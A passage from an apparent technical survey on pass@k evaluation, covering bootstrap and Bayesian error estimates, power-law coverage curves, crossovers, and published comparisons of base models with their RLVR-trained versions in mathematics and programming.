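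The bootstrap, which estimates error by resampling the data, can measure both. To measure the sampling error, a program keeps the problems fixed, redraws n responses with replacement from each problem's n recorded responses, recomputes pass@k and averages it over the problems. After perhaps 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

To include the error from the choice of problems, the program redraws the problems instead. From a set of 30, it draws 30 with replacement, keeps each problem's recorded counts, and averages the pass@k estimates. The interval from repeated redraws covers both the error from choosing problems and the error from sampling responses, because the recorded counts already contain sampling noise. Redrawing the responses as well would count that noise twice. If this second interval is much wider than the first, the researcher needs more problems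 rather than more responses.

A comparison of a model before and after training should use the same problems for both versions in each redraw and record the difference in their scores. This removes the variation caused by some problems being hard for both versions. A paired test on the problems gained and lost also removes it.

Redrawing responses works badly when k is close to n. A problem with no successes has none in any redraw, so its error appears to be zero. With one success in 256 responses and k = 256, the estimate is 1, but 37% of redraws miss the successful response, so the average over redraws falls to 0.63. The bootstrap draws with replacement, so it has the same bias as the c/n shortcut. Using an n several times larger than k largely avoids the problem.

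The usual margin of error, 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, is also unreliable for small problem sets. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many observations follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, if a model solves all 30 problems, the formula gives a margin of zero. For pass@k, the paper proposes a Bayesian model instead.

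### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian method starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each value of p is before sampling, and updates it with the observed counts. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing pass@k with such an estimate. It argues that pass@k gives unstable rankings when there are few responses, particularly as k approaches n, and offers no simple way to decide whether a difference in scores is real.

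The default prior treats every p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After c successes in n attempts at a problem, the updated estimate of p is (c + 1)/(n + 2), and a model's score is the average of these estimates over all the problems. The method also gives a standard deviation σ for the score. It compares two models by dividing the difference in their scores by √(σ₁² + σ₂²). A result above 1.645 means at least 95% confidence that the order is right. The method also handles partial credit by replacing right and wrong with several graded categories.

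The proposed score was first tested on simulated models, each a set of 30 biased coins with known probabilities. It recovered the true ranking with fewer trials than pass@2, pass@4 or pass@8. For two simulated models with similar true accuracies, 60.8% and 62.1%, it gave the right order 84% of the time after 80 trials per question and 95% of the time after about 199.

They then ranked 11 real models on four mathematics competitions, with 80 trials per problem. On HMMT 2025, the ranking settled after an average of 44 trials with their score and about 70 with the best version of pass@k. On AIME 2025, the ranking did not reliably settle within 80 trials with either method.

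Both tests used the ranking by average accuracy, which is pass@1, as the "true" ranking. With the default prior, the method's score always ranks models exactly as average accuracy does, so it was bound to do well, and the tests don't show that it measures coverage better. If a base model has lower accuracy but wider coverage than its trained version, pass@256 *should* rank the two differently than pass@1 does. The method's intervals also treat the problems as fixed. The method is useful for deciding whether training improved single-attempt accuracy, but not for locating a capability boundary.

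Bayesian estimates of coverage depend heavily on the prior. If a problem has no successes in 256 attempts, a uniform prior on p gives an expected pass@256 of 50%, so a set of impossible problems would appear half solvable. A prior that puts more weight on very small p, such as Beta(0.1, 1), gives 7% from the same data.

It is therefore better to learn the prior from the results. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) fits one Beta distribution to a model's counts on 57 problems, then updates it for each problem. If the fitted distribution is Beta(a, b), the chance of at least one success in K further attempts is

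1 − B(a + c, b + n − c + K) / B(a + c, b + n − c)

where B is the beta function. The other problems thus help to determine how much hope an unsolved one deserves. A single Beta distribution may fit poorly if a test mixes easy problems with nearly impossible ones. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a mixture of several and derives 95% intervals, including for the chance that all k attempts succeed. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses fitted Beta distributions to predict pass@k beyond the number of responses drawn.

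A fitted prior helps most when generating responses takes so much compute that n cannot be much larger than k. When n is several times k, the unbiased estimator is safer because it does not need a prior. Hariri and colleagues suggest that a base model's results could serve as prior data for its fine-tuned version, which may save samples when ranking models. But when comparing a model's boundary before and after training, this shared prior would pull the trained model's estimates toward the base model's and hide both expansion and shrinkage, so each model should have its own prior.

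## How coverage grows with more attempts, and why two curves cross

A pass@k curve summarizes how the success probability, p, varies from problem to problem. Pass@k is one minus the average of (1 − p)^k over the problems, so the distribution of p determines the whole curve. Knowing pass@k at every k would also be enough to work out what share of the problems has each value of p. But the curve doesn't show which problems those are, so two models with identical curves may solve different ones.

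### From exponential decay to a power law

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially, because each extra attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. With p = 0.01, it halves about every 69 attempts.

The average failure rate over many problems usually falls much more slowly than the rate for a single problem. After k attempts, a model has almost certainly solved the problems whose chance of success per attempt, p, is well above 1/k. Nearly all the remaining failures come from problems with p around or below 1/k, so how fast the average falls depends on how many of these problems the test contains.

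The Beta distribution makes this precise. If p follows Beta(a, b), its density is p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b), where B is the beta function. The average failure rate after k attempts is the integral of this density times (1 − p)^k. Multiplying by (1 − p)^k only raises the exponent of 1 − p from b − 1 to b + k − 1, so the integral is again a beta function:

average failure rate = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b)

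For large k, this is close to

[Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × k^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. This is a power law: multiplying k by ten always divides the failure rate by the same factor, 10^a. The parameter b affects only the constant in front. The exponent a describes the density near p = 0, and a smaller a means more very hard problems and a slower fall.

The table compares two invented tests on which a model has the same pass@1, 23%.

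| Attempts | Failure rate if every problem has p = 0.23 | Failure rate if p follows Beta(0.3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 10 | 7% | 44% |
| 100 | 4 in a trillion | 22.5% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 11.3% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 5.7% |

The power law also holds for distributions other than the Beta. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the average failure rate falls as k^(−a) whenever the density of p near zero behaves like p^(a−1), and that under mild conditions no other kind of distribution produces that power law. If p never drops below some positive minimum, the average failure rate eventually falls exponentially. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes a case in between, in which the density vanishes so quickly near zero that the failure rate falls faster than any power of k.

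A real test has a limited number of problems, so a power law can hold only over a range of k. Once k is large enough that even the hardest solvable problem is likely to be solved, the failure rate falls exponentially. If some problem has no response that can pass the verifier, the failure rate levels off instead. Brown and colleagues found one such case in GSM8K, a set of school math problems. With 10,000 attempts per problem, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved every problem except one, whose reference answer was wrong.

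### The measured curves

Brown and colleagues drew the curves that started this line of work. They sampled up to 10,000 responses per problem on mathematics and programming problems, and 250 per problem on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub. Coverage rose a great deal even for very weak models. Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of competition problems from the MATH dataset with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

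They modelled these curves with an exponentiated power law,

coverage ≈ exp(−s × k^(−r))

where s and r are positive numbers fitted separately for each model and test. When coverage is close to 1, this is nearly 1 − s × k^(−r), so the failure rate falls as a power law. Most of the curves followed this form well, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct's curve on formal proofs clearly did not.

Schaeffer and colleagues explained the form using the same data. For the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, they confirmed that failure on each problem falls exponentially with more attempts, and that the distribution of p has the long tail of very hard problems that a power law requires. The fitted exponent r rose from 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.37 for the largest. Making ten times as many attempts therefore reduces the negative logarithm of coverage by 36% for the smallest model and 57% for the largest.

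Brown and colleagues also observe that the curves of models from one family have the same shape and differ only in how far they are shifted along a logarithmic axis. This holds only approximately, since exact shifts would give every model the same exponent r. The fits are also approximate. For Pythia-160M, the fitted formula gives 61% at 10,000 attempts, close to the measured 57%, but at one attempt it gives 0.14%, half the measured value.

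Schaeffer and colleagues also explained an exception to the power law. In data on jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse), the failure rate for most models fell as a power law in the number of attempts, but for Llama 3 8B it fell faster. Every harmful prompt had worked on that model within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of very hard prompts.

They suggest that power laws are common because people who build tests deliberately include a spread of difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to report a striking pattern. If so, the exponent describes a model on a particular test and may change on a different test.

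### Predicting coverage from fewer samples

Drawing 10,000 responses per problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to predict pass@k at large k from far fewer responses. The simplest method fits a curve to pass@k at small k and extends it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* lists several flaws in this method. Ordinary regression assumes that the estimates are independent and equally noisy, but estimates at different k come from the same samples, and some are noisier than others. The slope at small k can also be a poor guide to the slope at large k, because the first may depend mostly on a large group of moderately hard problems and the second on a few much harder ones.

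Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimated the distribution of p and calculated the curve from it. On synthetic data with a known exponent, their estimate had about a tenth of the error of regression. On the real data, where the exponent was unknown, they could show only that the two methods roughly agreed when each used all the samples.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* found that fitting the distribution by sorting problems into bins by estimated success rate put too much weight on very hard problems and so underestimated pass@k. It instead fits a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem. It also gives each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. Easy problems soon stop receiving attempts, which leaves most of them for the hard problems that determine pass@k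 at large k.

The paper tested the method on existing sets of 10,000 samples per problem. The method used at most 10,000 samples in total, or fewer than 100 per problem, to predict pass@k for k up to 1,000. Its predictions were closer to the measured values than those of the other methods, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of theirs.

Two of its comparisons are too favorable to the method, however. The paper reports that regression often predicted pass rates above 100%, but the regression it describes fits coverage with a plain power law, which has no upper limit, rather than with Brown and colleagues' formula, which cannot exceed 100%. In a synthetic test with only four samples per problem on average, the method's typical error at k = 1,000 was less than half a percentage point, compared with 17 points for the binned method with evenly spread samples. But that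 test drew its success probabilities from a uniform distribution, which is a Beta distribution, so the shape the method assumes was bound to be right.

Other work uses the same link between the distribution and the curve. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) relates the Beta parameters to a model's size and amount of training data to forecast pass@k for unevaluated models. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) estimates the exponent by discarding each problem once the model solves it, which avoids drawing the full number of samples for every problem.

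All these forecasts rest on an assumption about very hard problems that the samples cannot test. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that with n samples per problem, the counts of successes determine pass@k up to k = n but generally not beyond, however many problems there are. For example, problems with p = 0.001 and problems with p = 0.0001 both show no success in 16 samples at least 98% of the time. In 1,000 attempts, the model would solve 63% of the first kind and 10% of the second.

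They measured this uncertainty on Brown and colleagues' data. For each test, they calculated the lowest and highest failure rates at k = 1,000 that fit the counts from 16 or 64 samples per problem. They assumed an unlimited number of problems of the same kind to remove ordinary sampling noise.

| Llama 3 model and test | Failure rate at k = 1,000 | Range that fits 16 samples | Range that fits 64 samples | Beta forecast from 64 samples |
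|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% | 8.7% |
| 70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.55% | 3.1% to 3.2% | 4.3% |
| 70B, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% | 0.001% |
| 70B, CodeContests | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% | 72.3% |

(The Beta forecasts use slightly smoothed counts. Smoothing changes the true failure rate on CodeContests, the competitive programming set, to 68.1%, so the forecast there is less accurate than it looks. The other true rates barely change.)

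Sixteen samples leave the failure rate very uncertain on MATH, while 64 nearly determine it on all four tests. Singh and Singh caution that this depends on the exact distribution of p, and no simple measure of difficulty predicts how wide the range will be. Ordinary noise adds more uncertainty on a real test of 100 to 150 problems.

The Beta forecasts miss coverage by at most about 4 percentage points, which is good enough for many purposes. They are much worse at predicting how often a strong model still fails. On GSM8K, the forecast failure rate is about 200 times too low because of one problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. That problem is far harder than all the others, and a smooth Beta distribution fitted to the rest assigns almost no probability to problems that hard.

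Extrapolation is therefore a poor way to establish that two models' curves cross. If they have not crossed by k = n, whether they cross later depends on the hardest problems, and the samples contain the least information about those. RLVR may make extrapolation even harder if it leaves some problems with p = 0. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* includes an artificial test in which half the problems had p = 0.3 and half were impossible. With samples spread evenly across problems, its method overestimated pass@1,000 because it could not tell impossible problems from hard ones.

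### A worked crossover

Suppose that a base model has p = 0.05 on each of 100 problems. After RLVR, the trained model has p = 0.5 on 80 of them and p = 0 on the other 20. Pass@1 has risen from 5% to 40%. The two curves are

base: 1 − 0.95^k

trained: 0.8 × (1 − 0.5^k)

The trained model's curve rises to 80% almost at once and stays there. The base model's curve climbs slowly toward 100%. It passes 80% when 0.95^k falls to 0.2, at k = 31.4, so the base model is ahead from 32 attempts on.

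Training made 20 problems impossible in this example, but the crossover alone doesn't show that, because almost the same crossover appears if the trained model keeps a success probability of 0.001 on those problems.

| | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 256 | k = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 33.7% | 80.6% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| Trained, 20 problems at p = 0 | 40% | 79.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
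| Trained, 20 problems at p = 0.001 | 40% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 84.5% | 99.7% |

The crossover moves only from 31.4 to 32.0, although the trained model can now solve every problem. The two cases differ mainly far beyond the crossover, where one curve stays flat and the other keeps rising. An experiment may not show even this difference, because 256 samples on each of the 20 problems would probably contain no correct answers when p is 0.0001.

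An exact formula shows where the crossover comes from. Let F(p) be the share of problems on which a model's success probability is at most p. The trained model's lead at k attempts is then

∫ k(1 − p)^(k−1) × [F_base(p) − F_trained(p)] dp, from p = 0 to 1

As k grows, the weight k(1 − p)^(k−1) becomes concentrated near p = 0. In the example with zeros, the bracket is +0.8 for p between 0.05 and 0.5, because far fewer of the trained model's problems have success rates at or below p. It is −0.2 for p below 0.05, because only the trained model has problems with success rates that low. The positive range outweighs the negative one at small k, so the trained model leads there, but it falls behind at large k as the weight shifts to the negative range.

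Average accuracy can hide a loss of coverage for the same reason. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) points out that moving success from problems with low p to problems with high p lowers pass@k even when the average, pass@1, stays the same. It reports this polarization in a robot policy trained on human demonstrations. Late in training, more of the 500 starting conditions led to failure on all 32 attempts, and more led to very frequent success. This training was supervised, like that of Cobbe and colleagues, but *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives the same explanation for the crossovers that Yue and colleagues measured after RLVR.

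RLVR does not necessarily produce a crossover. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that, under two assumptions, the base model must overtake the trained one at large k, though its subtitle says that every pass@1 gain comes with a pass@k loss. The first assumption implies that training lowers p on at least one problem, and the second implies that it lowers p on the hardest problem. In the paper's own checks, a crossover appeared in all 400 instances where the second assumption held and in none of the 400 where it failed. Whether actual training satisfies that assumption has to be tested empirically.

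### What follows from a crossover

A real crossover proves that training lowered p on at least one problem. If p had risen or stayed the same on every problem, the trained model's curve would be at least as high as the base model's at every k. Anyone who can make more attempts per problem than the crossover value, and can recognize a correct response, will solve more of these problems with the base model.

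This holds only if the crossing is real. The curves are often close where they cross, and a researcher who compares them at every k has many chances to find a crossing caused by noise. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) therefore uses a paired bootstrap that also accounts for the correlation between estimates at different k.

Even a real crossover does not show that the base model sets a limit on what RLVR can teach. Suppose the base model has p = 0.05 on 90 problems and p = 0 on ten. The trained model has p = 0.5 on 80 problems, including those ten, and p = 0 on the other 20. The base model leads from k = 43 onwards, yet the trained model can solve ten problems that the base model cannot. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* also interprets a crossover as a sign of how training redistributes success among problems, not as a ceiling on ability.

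Even if the curves never cross, the trained model may have lost some problems that the base model could solve. For example, if the base model has p = 0.05 on 80 problems and p = 0 on the other 20, and the trained model has p = 0.5 on those 20 and on 65 of the 80 but p = 0 on the remaining 15, the trained model leads at every k even though it can no longer solve those 15.

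## What base models and their RL-trained versions score

Yue and colleagues compared the pass@k of base models and their RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In all three, the trained model scored higher at k = 1, but the base model overtook it as k grew, usually within tens or hundreds of samples. Other teams have since trained models that score higher than their base models at every k measured. Differences in the starting model, training problems, training length and tests probably explain much of the conflict.

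### The pattern across three fields

In mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared pretrained models with RLVR versions that other teams had already published. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the RLVR versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that used GRPO and rewarded correct answers but not format. The six tests ranged from the school problems of GSM8K to the 2024 AIME. Yue and colleagues drew 128 samples per problem on most tests and 1,024 on the two small competition sets. With more samples, the base models caught up on every test. Even Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on the 2024 AIME, eventually fell behind.

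Yue and colleagues tested two programming models, mainly on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming contest problems. CodeR1-Zero was trained from an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 832 steps on 12,000 problems, and DeepCoder-14B started from a distilled model. A wrong program rarely passes a whole set of unit tests by luck, so these results avoid one objection to the mathematical results, which is that bad reasoning can still end in the right number. They also checked some of the mathematical reasoning by hand. For visual reasoning, they trained a Qwen model on geometry problems and tested it on mathematics with images, leaving out multiple-choice questions. The base model again had the wider coverage.

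### Coverage over 450 training steps

Published models differ in many ways at once, so Yue and colleagues also ran their own training. They trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500, which comes from a different source. Each training step used 128 problems with 8 responses to each.

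| | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| Step 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| Step 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| Step 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

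On the test problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8, which is well within sampling noise. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Accuracy on the training problems rose by another 16.4 points over those 300 steps, so most of the late gain was specific to problems the model had trained on. At 128 problems a step, 450 steps are about 29 passes through the 2,000 training problems.

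Coverage fell on the training problems too, by 2.9 points. That is slightly less than the worst-case noise margin of 3.1 points, but coverage fell at every checkpoint, so the model probably lost some solutions to the problems it was trained on.

### The sampling efficiency gap

Yue and colleagues defined the sampling efficiency gap as the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. They used it to measure how far training had made the model reliable on problems the base model could already sometimes solve. A gap of zero could mean that the trained model solves on its first attempt every problem the base model solves at least once in 256 attempts.

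They compared six algorithms, which differ mainly in how they select training problems and what they compare each response's reward with. The gaps below come from their table of scores on the 821 test problems.

| | Pass@1, test problems | Gap, in points | Pass@256, test problems | Pass@256, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 58.9 | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 44.0 | 68.3% | 97.2% |
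| PPO | 26.8% | 42.3 | 69.2% | 97.2% |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 45.3 | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 41.0 | 69.2% | 97.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 41.1 | 69.7% | 96.8% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 42.6 | 67.0% | 96.4% |

In the paper's text, the gap remaining after training ranges from 43.9 points for GRPO to 42.6 for RLOO, the best algorithm. In its table, however, the remaining gap is 41.0 for RLOO and 45.3 for ReMax, the worst algorithm, while 42.6 is the value for DAPO. The error does not affect the paper's conclusion that the algorithms perform similarly and leave most of the gap open. Even RLOO closed only 17.9 of the 58.9 points, or 30%.

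The size of the gap is less informative than it seems. It is only 21 to 23 points on MATH-500, and on any test it would grow if the base model had 1,024 attempts instead of 256, even with no change to the trained model. The definition also treats the base model's coverage as an upper limit for the trained model, which is disputed. A trained model could narrow the gap by solving problems that the base model never solved.

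*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows sharpening more directly. It isolated 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved 23.5% of them with one random sample and all 29 within 64 samples. However, a base model would be expected to solve problems this easy with enough samples.

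### A tie after 150 steps

The table of six algorithms does not support the claim that base models always score higher at large k. On the 821 test problems, the PPO and RLOO models are within one problem of the base model at pass@256, and the Reinforce++ model solves five more than the base model. On MATH-500, the models trained with all six algorithms solve between one and six more problems than the base model. The table's GRPO scores are from step 150.

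These results don't show expansion and are best read as a tie between the base and trained models. The differences on the test problems are well within sampling noise. The six leads on MATH-500 are not independent, because they all use the same measurement of the base model, and a slightly low score there by chance would put every algorithm ahead. MATH-500 is also contaminated, and the base model is already close to the maximum score on it. Moderate training more than doubled accuracy on the test problems without measurably reducing coverage for three of the six algorithms, and the clear loss of coverage came with longer training.

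Changes to the training recipe also affected coverage. DAPO discards problems on which the model's responses are all right or all wrong, which requires three to six times as many samples per batch. It reached the highest pass@1 on the training problems, 31.4%, but the lowest pass@256 on the test problems. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of responses per problem from 8 to 32 with GRPO, pass@128 improved slightly, though the base model still overtook the trained one. Adding a penalty for drifting from the base model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse, which is surprising because the penalty should preserve the base model's behavior.

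### Distillation compared with RLVR

Yue and colleagues set DeepSeek's distilled model, whose coverage was well above that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, beside Oat-Zero-7B, an RLVR version of the same pretrained model. They conclude that a stronger teacher gives the student new ways of reasoning, whereas RLVR only selects among those it already has. (They support the second half of this with the probabilities that base models assign to trained models' solutions.)

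The result shows that coverage of these problems can grow a great deal without a larger network. It is weaker evidence about distillation and RLVR as methods, because the two models did not receive equal amounts of training or information. The distilled model learned from the responses of a far larger model that had been trained with reinforcement learning. It also writes long responses, so it probably used much more computation for the same number of samples.

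Distillation does not always give higher accuracy than RLVR. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, applied RLVR to distilled models and compared them with models that NVIDIA had distilled more heavily for mathematics. At 14 billion parameters, the RLVR model scored 67.4% on the 2025 AIME and the heavily distilled model scored 63.0%. At 7 billion, the RLVR model scored 53.6% and the heavily distilled model 61.2%. These are single-attempt scores, so they don't show which method gives wider coverage.

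### Long training from distilled models

ProRL is the best-known counterexample to Yue and colleagues' conclusion. As Cheng and colleagues summarize it, the ProRL paper found that prolonged training can discover strategies that the base model does not reach even with extensive sampling, especially in fields where the base model starts out weak. (Wu and colleagues later re-measured the model with larger budgets.)

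*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao et al., 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained the model. The team started from a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters and used 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To keep the model's responses varied, they sampled at a temperature of 1.2 during training, allowed larger increases than decreases in a token's probability, and penalized drift from a reference copy. When progress stalled, they replaced the reference copy with the current model and continued. The training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours.

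Single-attempt scores, estimated from 16 samples per problem, rose by about 15 points in mathematics, 14 in programming and 55 on logic puzzles. A rise in average accuracy can't show whether the solutions were new. Part of the gain on the puzzles came from learning the answer format, since the starting model often didn't use the required answer tags and scored badly even on simple arithmetic as a result. On harder groups of puzzles, the trained model often made little progress, which the team attributes to missing skills or background knowledge.

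*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training a later version of ProRL whose scores had levelled off after 3,000 steps. Another 535 steps with 16 responses per problem raised its mathematics score only from 61.7 to 62.0. With 512 responses per problem instead, 191 steps raised it to 63.0 and raised the puzzle score from 61.3 to 63.1. *BroRL* describes this as pushing the boundaries of reasoning, but the evidence is again average scores. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. The paper calls this a genuine gain in reasoning, but its evidence has the same limitation.

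AceReason-Nemotron provides stronger evidence because it measures coverage at large k. Chen, Yang and colleagues started from DeepSeek's distilled models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and trained them on about 49,000 mathematics problems and 8,520 programming problems. They raised the limit on response length in stages from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens and moved to harder problems as the model improved. To prevent the responses from becoming too uniform, they updated the model only once after each batch, so it always learned from its own latest responses.

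They first drew 128 responses per problem and compared pass@k up to k = 64. At every k, both trained models scored higher than their base models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and about 10 points higher on two versions of LiveCodeBench. They then drew 1,024 responses per problem from the 7-billion-parameter models on the newer version of LiveCodeBench, which has problems from February to May 2025. The trained model stayed about 10 points ahead from k = 1 to k = 1,024.

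That comparison avoids several common weaknesses by using the exact starting model, an ample length limit and a test that is hard to pass by guessing. The problems are also newer than the distilled model, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, so the starting model had little chance to memorize them. The eleven points that show a steady lead all come from the same pool of responses, so they are not separate confirmations. The lead lasts through k = 1,024, but the curves could still meet at 10,000.

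Yue and colleagues' result for DeepCoder-14B seems to contradict this, since DeepCoder and the larger AceReason model started from the same distilled model and both teams tested on LiveCodeBench. However, the two models' rewards differed in quality. Chen, Yang and colleagues found programs that passed all of DeepCoder's selected tests but failed the official ones. When they added unfiltered problems of this kind to their own training data, accuracy on held-out problems suddenly dropped partway through training. The two teams also used different training problems and sampling budgets, so the tests may not explain the conflicting results.

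### Different tasks and model sizes

Cheng and colleagues used the same recipe to train their GURU models from pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, using 92,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. On the 2024 AIME, the smaller GURU model fell behind its base model when k exceeded 64, while the larger one stayed ahead of its base model at every k they tested.

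On Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, both trained models stayed ahead of their base models. The smaller model's curve levelled off at about k = 32, while the larger model's kept rising. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining data contains much more mathematics than Zebra-style puzzles, so models already have mathematical skill for reinforcement learning to draw out but have more to learn about the puzzles.

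In a separate experiment that supports this, the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 3,000 problems from one field at a time and tested on all the others. Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training problems came from other fields, but scores in logic, simulation and tables improved substantially only with training in the same field. Three other published models, trained with RLVR from the same Qwen model mainly on mathematics and science, scored 1% or less on Zebra puzzles, while GURU scored 39%.

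A model that improves only after training in the same field may have learned the answer format for a kind of puzzle it had rarely seen, rather than a new way to reason. Cheng and colleagues tried to limit this problem by training until scores levelled off and by repeating the experiment with the larger model, which follows instructions better. Those steps make the comparison between training fields fairer, but formatting errors can still lower the base model's pass@k scores.

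Model size alone does not explain the AIME results either. DAPO-32B and the larger GURU model both started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B, but on the same 30 problems, the base model overtook DAPO-32B and not the GURU model. The two teams used different training problems, temperatures and top-p values, any of which could explain the difference. A few lucky solutions could also explain it, since there were only 30 problems.

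### A curriculum with a little teaching

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its responses fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to address this by adding a few worked solutions. They sampled the model 256 times on each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the weaker model could solve. They fine-tuned the weaker model on these solutions, ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the whole process twice.

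The tests covered five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on two years of the AIME and on MATH-500. Averaged over the 15 pairs of model and test, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Results varied widely. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, pass@256 was 73.6% before training, 55.4% with ordinary RLVR and 88.0% with the curriculum. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR did better than the curriculum on two of the three tests.

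Some of the base models' scores, however, are too low to be credible. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled reasoning model, solves 15.2% of MATH-500 with one attempt and 78.2% with 256. In Chen, Yang and colleagues' table, an older and slightly smaller distilled model solves 92.8% with one attempt. A length limit that cuts off long reasoning or a mismatch in format could cause this gap. Qwen3-8B and the Llama model also start far below their usual accuracy. In these cases, training may have taught the models to finish within the limit or to format their answers correctly, and either would look like expansion.

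The two Qwen2.5 models have more plausible starting scores, and their pass@256 rose by an average of 9.5 points. But nearly all of that gain comes from the AIME, where they improved by 10 to 19 points, or three to six problems. On MATH-500, each gained less than two points. The single-attempt results also contain an error. The main table lists Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on MATH-500 after the curriculum as 63.9%, but the table of full curves lists 46.1% for one attempt and 63.9% for two.

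Even if the gains are real, they do not show what RLVR can do alone, because the worked solutions are a form of distillation, which Yue and colleagues already accept can expand coverage. The more interesting possibility is that very little distillation is enough, since each model received only 60 to 103 solutions over the three rounds. To separate the effect of the solutions from that of the reinforcement learning, Cai and colleagues would also need to test models that received the solutions but not the GRPO training that follows.

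### What separates the results

Longer training is associated with lower coverage in some studies and higher coverage in others, so the number of training steps is a poor predictor of coverage. The number of times the model trains on each problem may matter more. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made 20 passes through about 7,500 MATH problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The base model's average pass@256 on those tests was 79.7%, so about half of the total drop occurred in the first five passes. ProRL and AceReason used many more problems and included measures to keep responses varied, but they also started from distilled models, so comparing the studies can't show which of these differences affected coverage.

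The overtraining paper offers better evidence because its experiments change one thing at a time. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is practically 100%, so further training on that problem cannot widen coverage but can still reduce the variety of responses. The researchers therefore trained separate versions of the model, each only on problems that the model had solved a given number of times in eight attempts. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both harder tests, while training on problems with more successes tended to lower it.

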